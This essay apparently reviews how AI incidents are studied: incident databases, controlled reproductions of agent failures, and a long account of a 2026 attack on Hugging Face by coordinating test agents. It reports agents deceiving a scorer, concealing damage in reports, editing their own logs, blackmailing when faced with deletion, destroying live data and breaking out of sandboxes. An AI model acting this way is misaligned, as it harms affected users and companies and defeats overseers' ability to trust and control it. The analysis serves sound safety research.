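Most published comparisons of AI incidents compare failures only with other failures, and none of the five studies below includes deployments in which nothing went wrong. This is partly because of the available data. Sidhu and colleagues, who call incident analysis "nascent in AI safety", point out that comparing incidents across a population requires a shared taxonomy and reporting system. Ezell and colleagues say that databases built from news reports mostly contain high-level information that suits broad classification.

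Most of these studies classify incidents. In *How Does AI Fail Us?*, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) analysed 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023. They used a computer-assisted form of grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the data instead of starting with a theory to test. They identified six modes of failure: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. They also proposed four links between these modes and the type of task the AI was performing. Such links can help predict how a task will fail if it fails, but not which tasks fail most often, because the sample contains no successful tasks. The incidents also predate the widespread use of coding agents, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

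In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traced the "chain of harm", the events that lead from a system's deployment to the damage. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional (harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm"). Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used, as when Starbucks used an algorithm to match shifts to expected customers and left its staff with unpredictable hours.

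Those first 200 incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann checked the scheme on 200 that were. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, the public record did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Because the sample was random, these figures are better estimates of what the database contains than most, but the category "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, so it describes what happened without explaining why. The finding that most incidents were unintentional depends partly on a coding rule, because Hoffmann treated harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless she had evidence that it was intentional.

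Her report goes further and claims that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". It supports this with a series of incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems. These incidents show that weak systems can do serious harm, but establishing how harm correlates with capability would require knowing how many weak and capable systems were in use. One of her examples provides much better causal evidence. A 2024 evaluation compared police work in Chicago before and after the city adopted ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire. Dispatches doubled, and officers reached emergency callers later and made fewer arrests. The years before ShotSpotter provided the missing comparison, although other things in Chicago may have changed as well.

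The incidents that matter most to theories of misalignment are in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues the 44 cases in its Frontier Risk Report. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR grades each incident on separate scales for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

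METR's catalogue can't show whether agents that overreach usually deceive people as well. METR found more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it chose the 18 it found most interesting. Deception makes an incident more interesting, so it is probably more common in the catalogue than among all the cheating METR saw. The counts for each model are also affected by selection. Thirteen of the incidents involve Anthropic's Mythos Preview and come from the company's own system cards, so that count depends on how much Anthropic looked for and chose to publish as well as on how the model behaved. METR explains its selection openly. The catalogue is good evidence that agents can behave in these ways and usefully classifies how they do it, but it doesn't establish an association or test causes.

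Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for factors associated with a public response to an incident, rather than with the failure itself. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. Its editors had tagged responses to 48 of the incidents, so the other 914 could serve as cases without a response. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, compared with 29% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely.

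The first of these gaps could be chance. The count was 16 of 48 incidents where about 22 would be expected, and a random draw of 48 would produce a count that low about one time in fifteen. The second gap is unlikely to be chance, but it may come from how the tag was applied. An official response is supposed to come from the developer or deployer, yet Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet that definition. When nobody knew who was responsible, often because the incident involved an anonymous deepfake, the editors had tagged reactions from parents, police and lawmakers. Timing may matter too. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, so if deepfake incidents are mostly recent, their reports were more likely to be tagged. The association is real within the database, but it is weak evidence about whether known companies respond less than unknown ones, because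 unknown companies can hardly respond at all.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious causal claim. It reports that misaligned AI caused 83.6% of workplace incidents and that 74% of the misaligned tasks were attributable to developers. Here "misaligned" means that a system's traits differed from those workers would have preferred, such as being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical. This is a much looser meaning than pursuing ends that nobody intended.

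De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues began with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, used the language model GPT-5 to pick out those that happened at work, and kept the 214 that involved tasks from a standard list. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about twelve pairs of opposite traits. GPT-5 then read the news coverage of each incident and judged whether the system had shown the trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. The researchers counted an incident as caused by misalignment if the system had shown the unwanted trait and the incident would not have happened with the opposite one. This gave 179 of the 214.

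The counterfactual question is the right one to ask, but GPT-5 answered it from news reports that already described the failure. Some traits nearly restate that failure. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and in the legal cases the system was "imaginative" because it had invented court rulings. A practical, precise AI would not have invented rulings, almost by definition, but that does not explain why this system did.

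The 83.6% figure also has no baseline from systems that worked. With twelve pairs of traits, most systems may fail to match workers' preferences on at least one. If each pair independently had a 14% chance of a mismatch, about 84% of systems would have at least one mismatch, even among those that never caused trouble. The counterfactual question should remove mismatches that made no difference, but nobody has tested GPT-5 on systems that worked to see how well it does this.

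The evidence about developers is weaker still. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed a mismatch to developers when the developers in their survey preferred the trait that workers did not want. Those developers were recruited for the study and had not built the systems in the incidents. The paper's own counts (293 of 378 task occurrences) also give 77.5% rather than 74%. Its close reading of individual incidents offers more direct evidence of an actual developer's priorities, though only for one system. An algorithm at Amazon dismissed delivery drivers largely on the basis of punctuality, and an Amazon engineer told a journalist that the company thought the programme's benefits far outweighed its "collateral damage".

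De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues could have run a better test with the data they had. The workers and developers had rated 171 tasks, but the researchers dropped 78 of them because they appeared in no incident. They could have checked whether the two groups disagreed less about those 78 tasks than about the 93 that did appear. They would also have needed to measure how often people use AI for each task, since some tasks may be missing from the incidents only because few people do. But if developers and workers disagreed just as much about the tasks with no recorded incidents, their disagreement would be a poor explanation for the incidents.

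## The case for reproducing incidents in controlled tests

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues relied on GPT-5 to judge what would have happened if each system had behaved differently. For many AI failures, researchers can test this by running the system again. They give an agent the same task, files and tools as in the incident and run it many times, because its behavior varies from run to run. Then they remove one suspected cause and repeat the runs. If the agent deletes a database in 30 of 50 runs with the suspected cause and in none of 50 without it, that is good evidence that the cause contributes to the deletions in that setting.

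Developers can copy a model exactly and test each copy in the same situation, and no copy remembers earlier runs. Air crash investigators can put other pilots in a simulator, but they cannot copy the crew that flew the aircraft. Reproducing an incident also gives researchers runs in which nothing goes wrong, which incident databases lack. And because researchers decide which runs include the suspected cause, they need not worry that some other difference explains the results, such as experienced teams choosing it more often.

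### Scheming research and the ape-language precedent

Researchers who study AI misconduct have not always used such controls. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises studies of "scheming" (pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically) and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The ape researchers relied on anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Nobody had worked out how often an ape that signed all day would produce an apt pair by chance, so the anecdote could not show that she had invented a word. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that apes could use language, documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.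 Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, as one would expect from an animal that had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to deceive a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person who needed help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block software). People who repeated the story seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model.

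A control helps only if it can rule out other explanations for the behaviour. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, models gave more wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects when told to than when asked for correct answers. That comparison mainly shows that models follow instructions. In some shutdown experiments, a model is told both to finish a set of maths problems and to switch itself off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control in which the model gets equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment may have nothing to do with avoiding shutdown.

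A researcher who worked on several of the criticised papers has accepted most of this criticism, but makes an exception for red-teaming, in which researchers look for any case that contradicts a developer's claim that its model always follows its specification. One such case disproves the claim, even without a control group. The exception is fair, but it applies only to showing that a failure is possible, not to establishing its cause or frequency.

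The two sides also disagree about words such as "belief" and "goal". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, since we learn little about the actor from the performance. The other side replies that users mostly deal with one role, the helpful assistant, so the goals displayed in that role matter for safety whatever the underlying model is like.

Experiments on blackmail show how much a simple control can reveal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study by Hopman and colleagues of models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion. The prompt included an instruction to analyse what the model's situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Most of that model's blackmail therefore depended on a sentence that a reader might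 have taken for harmless background.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University applied this method to reported incidents. They collected 253 reports, verified 244 against more detailed sources, and kept the 199 in which an agent's own decision caused the harm and no special training was needed to recreate it. From these they built 108 tests covering 96 incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language models to find the reports, write the tests and review them. Ordinary code then checks files, accounts and sent messages for harm, because agents often misreport what they did. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the damage in its final message in 57% of its harmful sessions.

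Each test treats an incident report as a causal claim about a hazard, the part of the environment that the report blames. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is:

τ_M = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

The term "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of observing where it occurs. The two versions of a test should differ only in the hazard, and the version without it is the matched control.

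In the test based on the Replit deletion, an agent must repair a broken search feature during a freeze on changes. The project's test suite shares a database with the live site and rebuilds one of its tables, so an agent that runs the suite to check its repair wipes live records. In the control, the suite uses a temporary database. The five models wiped live records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

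Across all 108 tests, the five models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The low rate in the controls is partly by design, because Wang and colleagues required that even a deliberately reckless script do no harm there. When the tests an agent runs use a temporary database, running them cannot wipe the live one, whether the agent is confused, careless or defiant. The control confirms that the damage came through the shared database, but it does not show why the agent ran the tests.

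ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 tests (89%), counting a test as a success if the harm occurred in even one session. The five current models, each given three attempts at most of the tests, reproduced the harm in just over half of the 108. The researchers then investigated the 51 failures, tried older or weaker models, and changed some of the tests.

| When the harm first occurred | Tests | Share |
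|---|---|---|
| First runs, with five current models | 57 | 53% |
| With older or weaker models, test unchanged | 23 | 21% |
| After changes to the test | 16 | 15% |
| Never | 12 | 11% |

The researchers could change a test only by giving the agent more turns, restoring a detail of the product, or removing something that the original report did not contain, and they made the same change to the controls. In four tests, for example, they restored automatic image display, which an attacker could use to extract data without a click. These corrections are reasonable, but the researchers kept looking until the harm appeared or they ran out of allowed changes, so 89% measures how often a persistent search succeeded. The first-attempt figure for current models is 53%.

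### Warnings, rules and the reasons for the harm

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed other parts of the tests while leaving the hazard in place. Each model repeated the 7 to 11 tests in which it had done harm at least twice in three sessions.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
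| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Task names the safe method | 17–60% |

Repeating the rule helped only a little. The rows are not perfectly comparable, since only some tests contained a rule or a safe method. A note that the tests would drop the production database worked much better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions after notes of this kind. This suggests that Sonnet usually did harm because it failed to connect its actions with the damage, since an agent indifferent to the damage would have had no reason to stop.

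That explanation does not fit every model. The researchers also went back to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions and let the same model choose again with one thing changed. Repeating the rule at least halved the harm in 32 of these sessions, 13 of them Sonnet's and none DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. In 22 of DeepSeek's 49 sessions and 15 of Gemini's 49, the model kept taking the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it. These sessions come closest to an agent overriding its user, though the model may not have used the warning it received.

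Wang and colleagues conclude that the environment and task matter far more than the model, since differences between tests explain 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models only 2%. That comparison covers five recent models, and the choice of model would probably matter more in a wider sample, because in 23 tests only older or weaker models did harm.

### What a successful reproduction proves

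A successful reproduction shows that the suspected cause, combined with the other conditions in the test, can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident.

The Replit test shows that an agent doing ordinary work can destroy live data through a shared database, which makes an honest mistake at Replit more plausible. But the test did not include the long conversation that preceded the real deletion or the empty database queries that the agent reported. The real agent may also have run a different command or known that the data were live.

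The result also depends on the model. GPT-5.6-luna kept the live records in all 66 of its Replit sessions, including 60 repeat runs, so most of the losses must have come from other models. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code, both models asked for permission because of the freeze and lost nothing.

Sometimes researchers can reproduce only part of an incident. In a test based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, 35 of 70 agents lacked a key they needed for their task. Eleven of them asked for it on a message board that was listed in their configuration file but that nobody had assigned to them. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is good evidence that listing the board led these agents to start coordinating. But they were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas OpenAI's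 models carried out the attack, and the test did not include the later escape from the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agents).

Whether a harm recurs in a test can also depend on which person or model rebuilt the incident. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing tests. Gemini then did harm at similar rates in the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) and the old ones (11 of 33), but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Chance explains some of the disagreement, since each test had only about three sessions, but a single rebuild is still weak evidence about a single incident.

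Failing to reproduce an incident is also weak evidence. If no harm occurs in 15 sessions, the true rate could still be about 20%. Of the 12 tests that never reproduced the harm, seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports on those incidents included little about what the agent had seen beforehand.

Investigators can learn more about the original event from reproducing it when they have its logs. They can rebuild the incident under each rival explanation and see which version leaves similar traces. Suppose the Replit logs contained several empty queries just before the deletion. If such queries appeared in 30 of 50 runs in which the agent mistook the live database for a copy, and in 5 of 50 in which it had lost the freeze order, finding them in the logs would multiply the odds of the first explanation against the second by six. These figures are invented, but experiments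 like these can supply the probabilities that Van Evera's tests need.

A similar approach can help investigate motives. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a developer who catches a coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused, and the right fix depends on which. *Model Incrimination* provides six environments for practising such investigations. In its method, the investigator first lists possible explanations. Anthropic uses a language model to propose explanations for odd behaviour. These come with experiments that edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic evaluates only the experiments and treats the explanations as possibly wrong, however convincing they sound.

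### Lost models, recognised tests and missing failures

Investigators often can't rerun the model that failed. Reports seldom name the model and its version, developers retire old models, and outsiders can't run models that a company uses only internally. Wang and colleagues therefore tested current models instead. In one incident, a wallet agent mistakenly transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the five current models repeated the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did. Neither result establishes what the original agent would do if rerun. Current models can also be difficult to test. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Developers are better placed to do this work if they keep the model and records of its inputs.

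Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites experiments in which behaviour changed when the prompt contained signs of testing. A matched control does not solve this problem, because a model might recognise both versions of the test and behave well in both, and researchers would then miss a cause that may operate in ordinary use. Recognition could also make behaviour look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles.

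Researchers disagree about how well models recognise tests. Summerfield and colleagues point out that one well-known study asked models whether a transcript came from an evaluation. A model can classify transcripts correctly without applying the same judgement to its own situation. Wang and colleagues checked for a related risk, that the incidents had appeared in the models' training data. Given the opening of each test, three models identified the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and the harm recurred about as often in those 12 as in the rest. Memory of the news stories is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the models could still have recognised that they were in a test.

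Even a perfectly realistic test reveals nothing about failures it leaves out. *InjecAgent* (2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, that measures whether agents obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. It combines one ordinary task for each of 17 tools with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compared these cases with the registry's 487 records. They found 92 recorded failures that no attacker had triggered, 87 of which had done real harm, and none of InjecAgent's cases tests for such failures.

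InjecAgent measures one kind of attack, so a good score on all 1,054 cases would provide almost no evidence about whether an agent might delete a live database while fixing a bug. This narrow scope is not a flaw, and the comparison does not show which kind of failure is more common.

The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected show the same gap. Researchers had demonstrated 89 attacks on commercial products, 88 of which involved an adversary. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker. In the tests, all five models did harm more often without an attacker than when they read hostile instructions, although DeepSeek's rates were nearly equal, at 29% and 28%. Attackers who supplied malicious tools or packages caused harm much more often, in 49% to 73% of sessions.

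Building tests from incidents helps close the gap, but it covers only failures that somebody has reported. Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose looking for new hypotheses in conversations with AI systems that users post online. These could reveal failures too technical or minor for the news.

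## Whether one incident can support a general claim: the 2026 Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI locked away the model that had carried out most of the attack, so outsiders could not rerun the attack. They had to work from the record of a single, very large incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined that record and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

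On 7 July OpenAI resumed testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and some ran for days. ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can break into 30 to 40% of the programs through the specified flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

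On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked the others for help by posting a message in a software store they all shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from submitting these answers because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer.

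The attack grew out of this work. Some agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other runs of the test, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds dropped other projects to join. About 700 took part in all, and they reached private data and internal systems. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

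According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first said that its agents broke in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier runs. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or earlier runs was the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, a theory built on OpenAI's first account would have started from a motive that was probably secondary.

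### The terms of the inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

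OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the inquiry. The investigators stated that OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those they marked. The marked cuts include details of how OpenAI had trained the internal model and some figures on the size of the test runs, which matter a good deal for explaining the attack.

METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express) criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms, and *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called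 the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

The inquiry would have been much weaker if it had ended after the two days originally planned. By the end of the first visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. These later proved to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, so the total rose to about 1,300. To check the new set, they drew 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in it. They discovered only on this visit that some agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions, and they found such changes in at least 96 transcripts. They could read only a small part of the material themselves and left the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the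 models that had taken part in the attack.

The evidence is unusually complete, which makes the account of the attack more reliable. But it covers only one week, so it cannot show how agents behave in other weeks, on other tasks or at other companies.

### Five explanations of the attack

Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists what OpenAI says went wrong: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Two of these, reward hacking and unauthorised communication, mostly name the behaviour that needs explaining. That behaviour has at least five possible causes, and several may have operated together.

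An agent that cannot complete its task honestly has more reason to look for another way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and the agent that started the message board asked for help only after deciding that its own task could not be done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that agents spent much more time on the board discussing the extremely difficult challenges. This evidence is fairly strong because the agents being compared ran on the same models in the same environment. But hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find a message board.

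Impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible one. Yet only about 1,200 used the board. An impossible task also gives an agent no particular reason to attack another company instead of reporting failure.

Training for persistence may have contributed to the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on the internal model, which OpenAI said it had trained "to be highly persistent and diligent", according to CyberScoop. The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* says that the longer a model reasoned about a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and write to the board. This fits the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if harder tasks caused both the long reasoning and the cheating.

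The 95% figure means little by itself, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched. We can roughly compare the agents that used the board. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the final set, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 35 of its 122 agents joined the attack (29%), compared with about 665 of the internal model's 1,074 (62%). The percentages are rounded and the Sol agents may have been running at different times, so this is only weak evidence that something about the internal model mattered.

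Training for cooperation, rather than persistence, could be the cause. CyberScoop also quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the model for collaboration among agents, and a researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to work together in certain settings. Agents on the board shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, accepted assignments from strangers, and sometimes risked their own results to gather information for the rest. In the busiest hour, 25 of the 100 new attackers acted partly because of an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. These observations favour cooperation training over persistence training, since a merely persistent agent would have had little reason to spend time helping others. But nobody has tested a version of the model without the cooperation training, and the investigators had no mandate to examine it.

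OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they could leave messages for one another in a store they all used. Without it, most of them would probably never have found one another. A partial reproduction by Wang and colleagues supports this, since no agent in it posted when shown only a read-only page. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July and erased the messages that earlier agents had left. New messages appeared within two days, and the agent that started the main board did not know that another board already existed. So the agents did not need old messages to copy, although training may already have taught them to look for such channels. The shared store explains how the agents could cooperate, but not why they used it to cheat.

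One possible explanation is that the agents had **a general disposition to cheat**, which they would also show in many settings other than ExploitGym. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done so too. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did.

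The agents did show some restraint, however. One declined to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third objected that this would manipulate a real person. Attributing the cheating to a disposition also explains little if the cheating is the only evidence for that disposition. The explanation becomes informative when it predicts other behaviour, for example that the same agents will cheat on tasks they could have completed honestly. The inquiry did not examine whether they would.

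The attack may have required most of these conditions at once, as well as the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. If the agents had known that no check existed, they could have submitted their answers on 9 July and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

### How the denominator changes the message

Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it, which on its own would suggest that agents rarely refused.

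| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| Used the board at any time up to 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents launched, if there were 80,000 | 80,000 | 0.9% |

The last two rows are illustrations, because the exact number launched is not public.

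The 90% figure describes agents that had already looked for help or for a way to cheat, found the board, and stayed on it. They were also reading messages from hundreds of others who were joining. Some took part only briefly. The figure does not mean that 90% of such models will attack a company when given the chance.

The figure of 3.5% can mislead in the other direction. Most of the agents launched never used the board, so they had no comparable invitation to refuse and shouldn't be counted as having behaved well. The low figure measures how often a run of this test ended in an attack on Hugging Face, while the high one indicates what happens once agents of this kind have gathered. Neither shows what an agent with a solvable task and no interest in cheating would have done if it had come across the board, which would be the best evidence of a general disposition.

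There is also a question of how many decisions these 700 amount to, since they were copies of two models reading the same messages.

### What the inquiry left out

METR's general proposal for such investigations included three questions that the agreement with OpenAI excluded: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

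Anyone building a theory of failure from the incident needs three kinds of evidence. Evidence of a wider pattern would show which systems and conditions the theory covers. Evidence about worse behaviour would show whether the agents had limits, such as the objection to emailing the dataset's owner, or had just not been tempted enough. Evidence from training would help to distinguish persistence from cooperation as explanations, since both predict much the same events in July.

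The excluded dates matter too, because agents had used unauthorised boards during training since May and later compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's technical report covered the full two months, but in less depth. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions when the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These earlier episodes are evidence of a pattern within OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence about agents elsewhere because they involve the same company and closely related models.

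### Crucial cases and Lieberson's objection

The attack shows that agents in separate test environments can organise themselves against an outside target without being told to cooperate. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that they would not. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", in a passage that *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* reproduces, and described it as evidence of what highly capable agents can do without proper safeguards.

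The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975) that a single case can sometimes test a theory, if it is a "crucial" case where it is especially hard for the theory to succeed or especially hard for it to fail. The standard example is Robert Michels's work on political parties. Michels claimed that a small group of leaders comes to control every large organisation, and he studied European socialist parties, whose members were committed to democracy. If a few leaders dominated even these parties, the same was probably true of organisations that cared less about democracy. Methodologists call this a least-likely case. In a most-likely case, where everything favours the theory, success is weak evidence for it but failure is strong evidence against it.

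Whether the Hugging Face attack was a least-likely case depends on the theory being tested. For the theory that agents cheat when they can, it was close to a most-likely case. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, switched off the filters that normally block such work, and given many of them impossible tasks. It had also trained the main model to persist, and agents had been breaking out of test environments for weeks. The theory would have been seriously weakened if no agent had cheated under these conditions, but the fact that many did supports it only modestly.

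The attack is harder to reconcile with the theory that each agent cares only about its own score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, so they thought they had little to lose. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then reasoned that its chances were probably near zero anyway. Another cancelled a risky experiment minutes before submitting it, because it judged the danger to its own result too great.

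Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. How much a successful prediction favours a theory depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an attack had a 60% chance under these conditions if the agents had a general disposition to cheat, and a 40% chance if the cause was a combination of impossible tasks, persistence training and a shared store. The attack would then multiply the odds in favour of the disposition by only 1.5. If agents doing solvable office work had organised the same attack, and the two probabilities were 5% and 0.1%, the odds would rise fifty-fold. This is why the same behaviour would have been much stronger evidence during ordinary work.

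In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson gave reasons to distrust causal conclusions drawn from comparing two or three cases to see which conditions differ, even when the cases are well chosen. In one of his examples, two drunk drivers each run a red light. One crashes into a car coming from the right, while the other meets nobody and gets home. Both were drunk, so a researcher who looks for the difference between the cases will blame the other car and dismiss the drinking. The method works only if causes always produce their effects, if they do not combine with one another, and if the researcher has listed and measured all of them correctly. Most social causes, like drunk driving, make their effects more likely but not certain.

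The suspected causes of the Hugging Face attack also seem to have made it more likely without guaranteeing it. Impossible tasks probably raise the chance of cheating, but thousands of agents with impossible tasks never joined the board. Four suspected causes also occurred together. The main model had been trained in both persistence and collaboration, it worked on a test full of impossible tasks, and it had access to a shared store. With one incident, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed, or whether any three would have been enough.

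Defenders of single-case research can reasonably reply that Lieberson was criticising comparisons between whole cases, not process tracing within one. The record shows an agent concluding that its task was impossible and asking for help straight afterwards. That sequence is better evidence of a link than the mere fact that both happened. The incident also allows comparisons between hard and easy tasks, between two models, and between the days before and after OpenAI erased the old messages.

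This answer works only for conditions that varied within the incident. Every agent was working on ExploitGym and had access to the same store, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened on another test or with separate stores. At most, the July evidence supports the general claim that models like these, on a test like this one, can turn a shared channel into a large joint effort to cheat, and that impossible tasks probably make this more likely.

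### Cotra's inference about takeover

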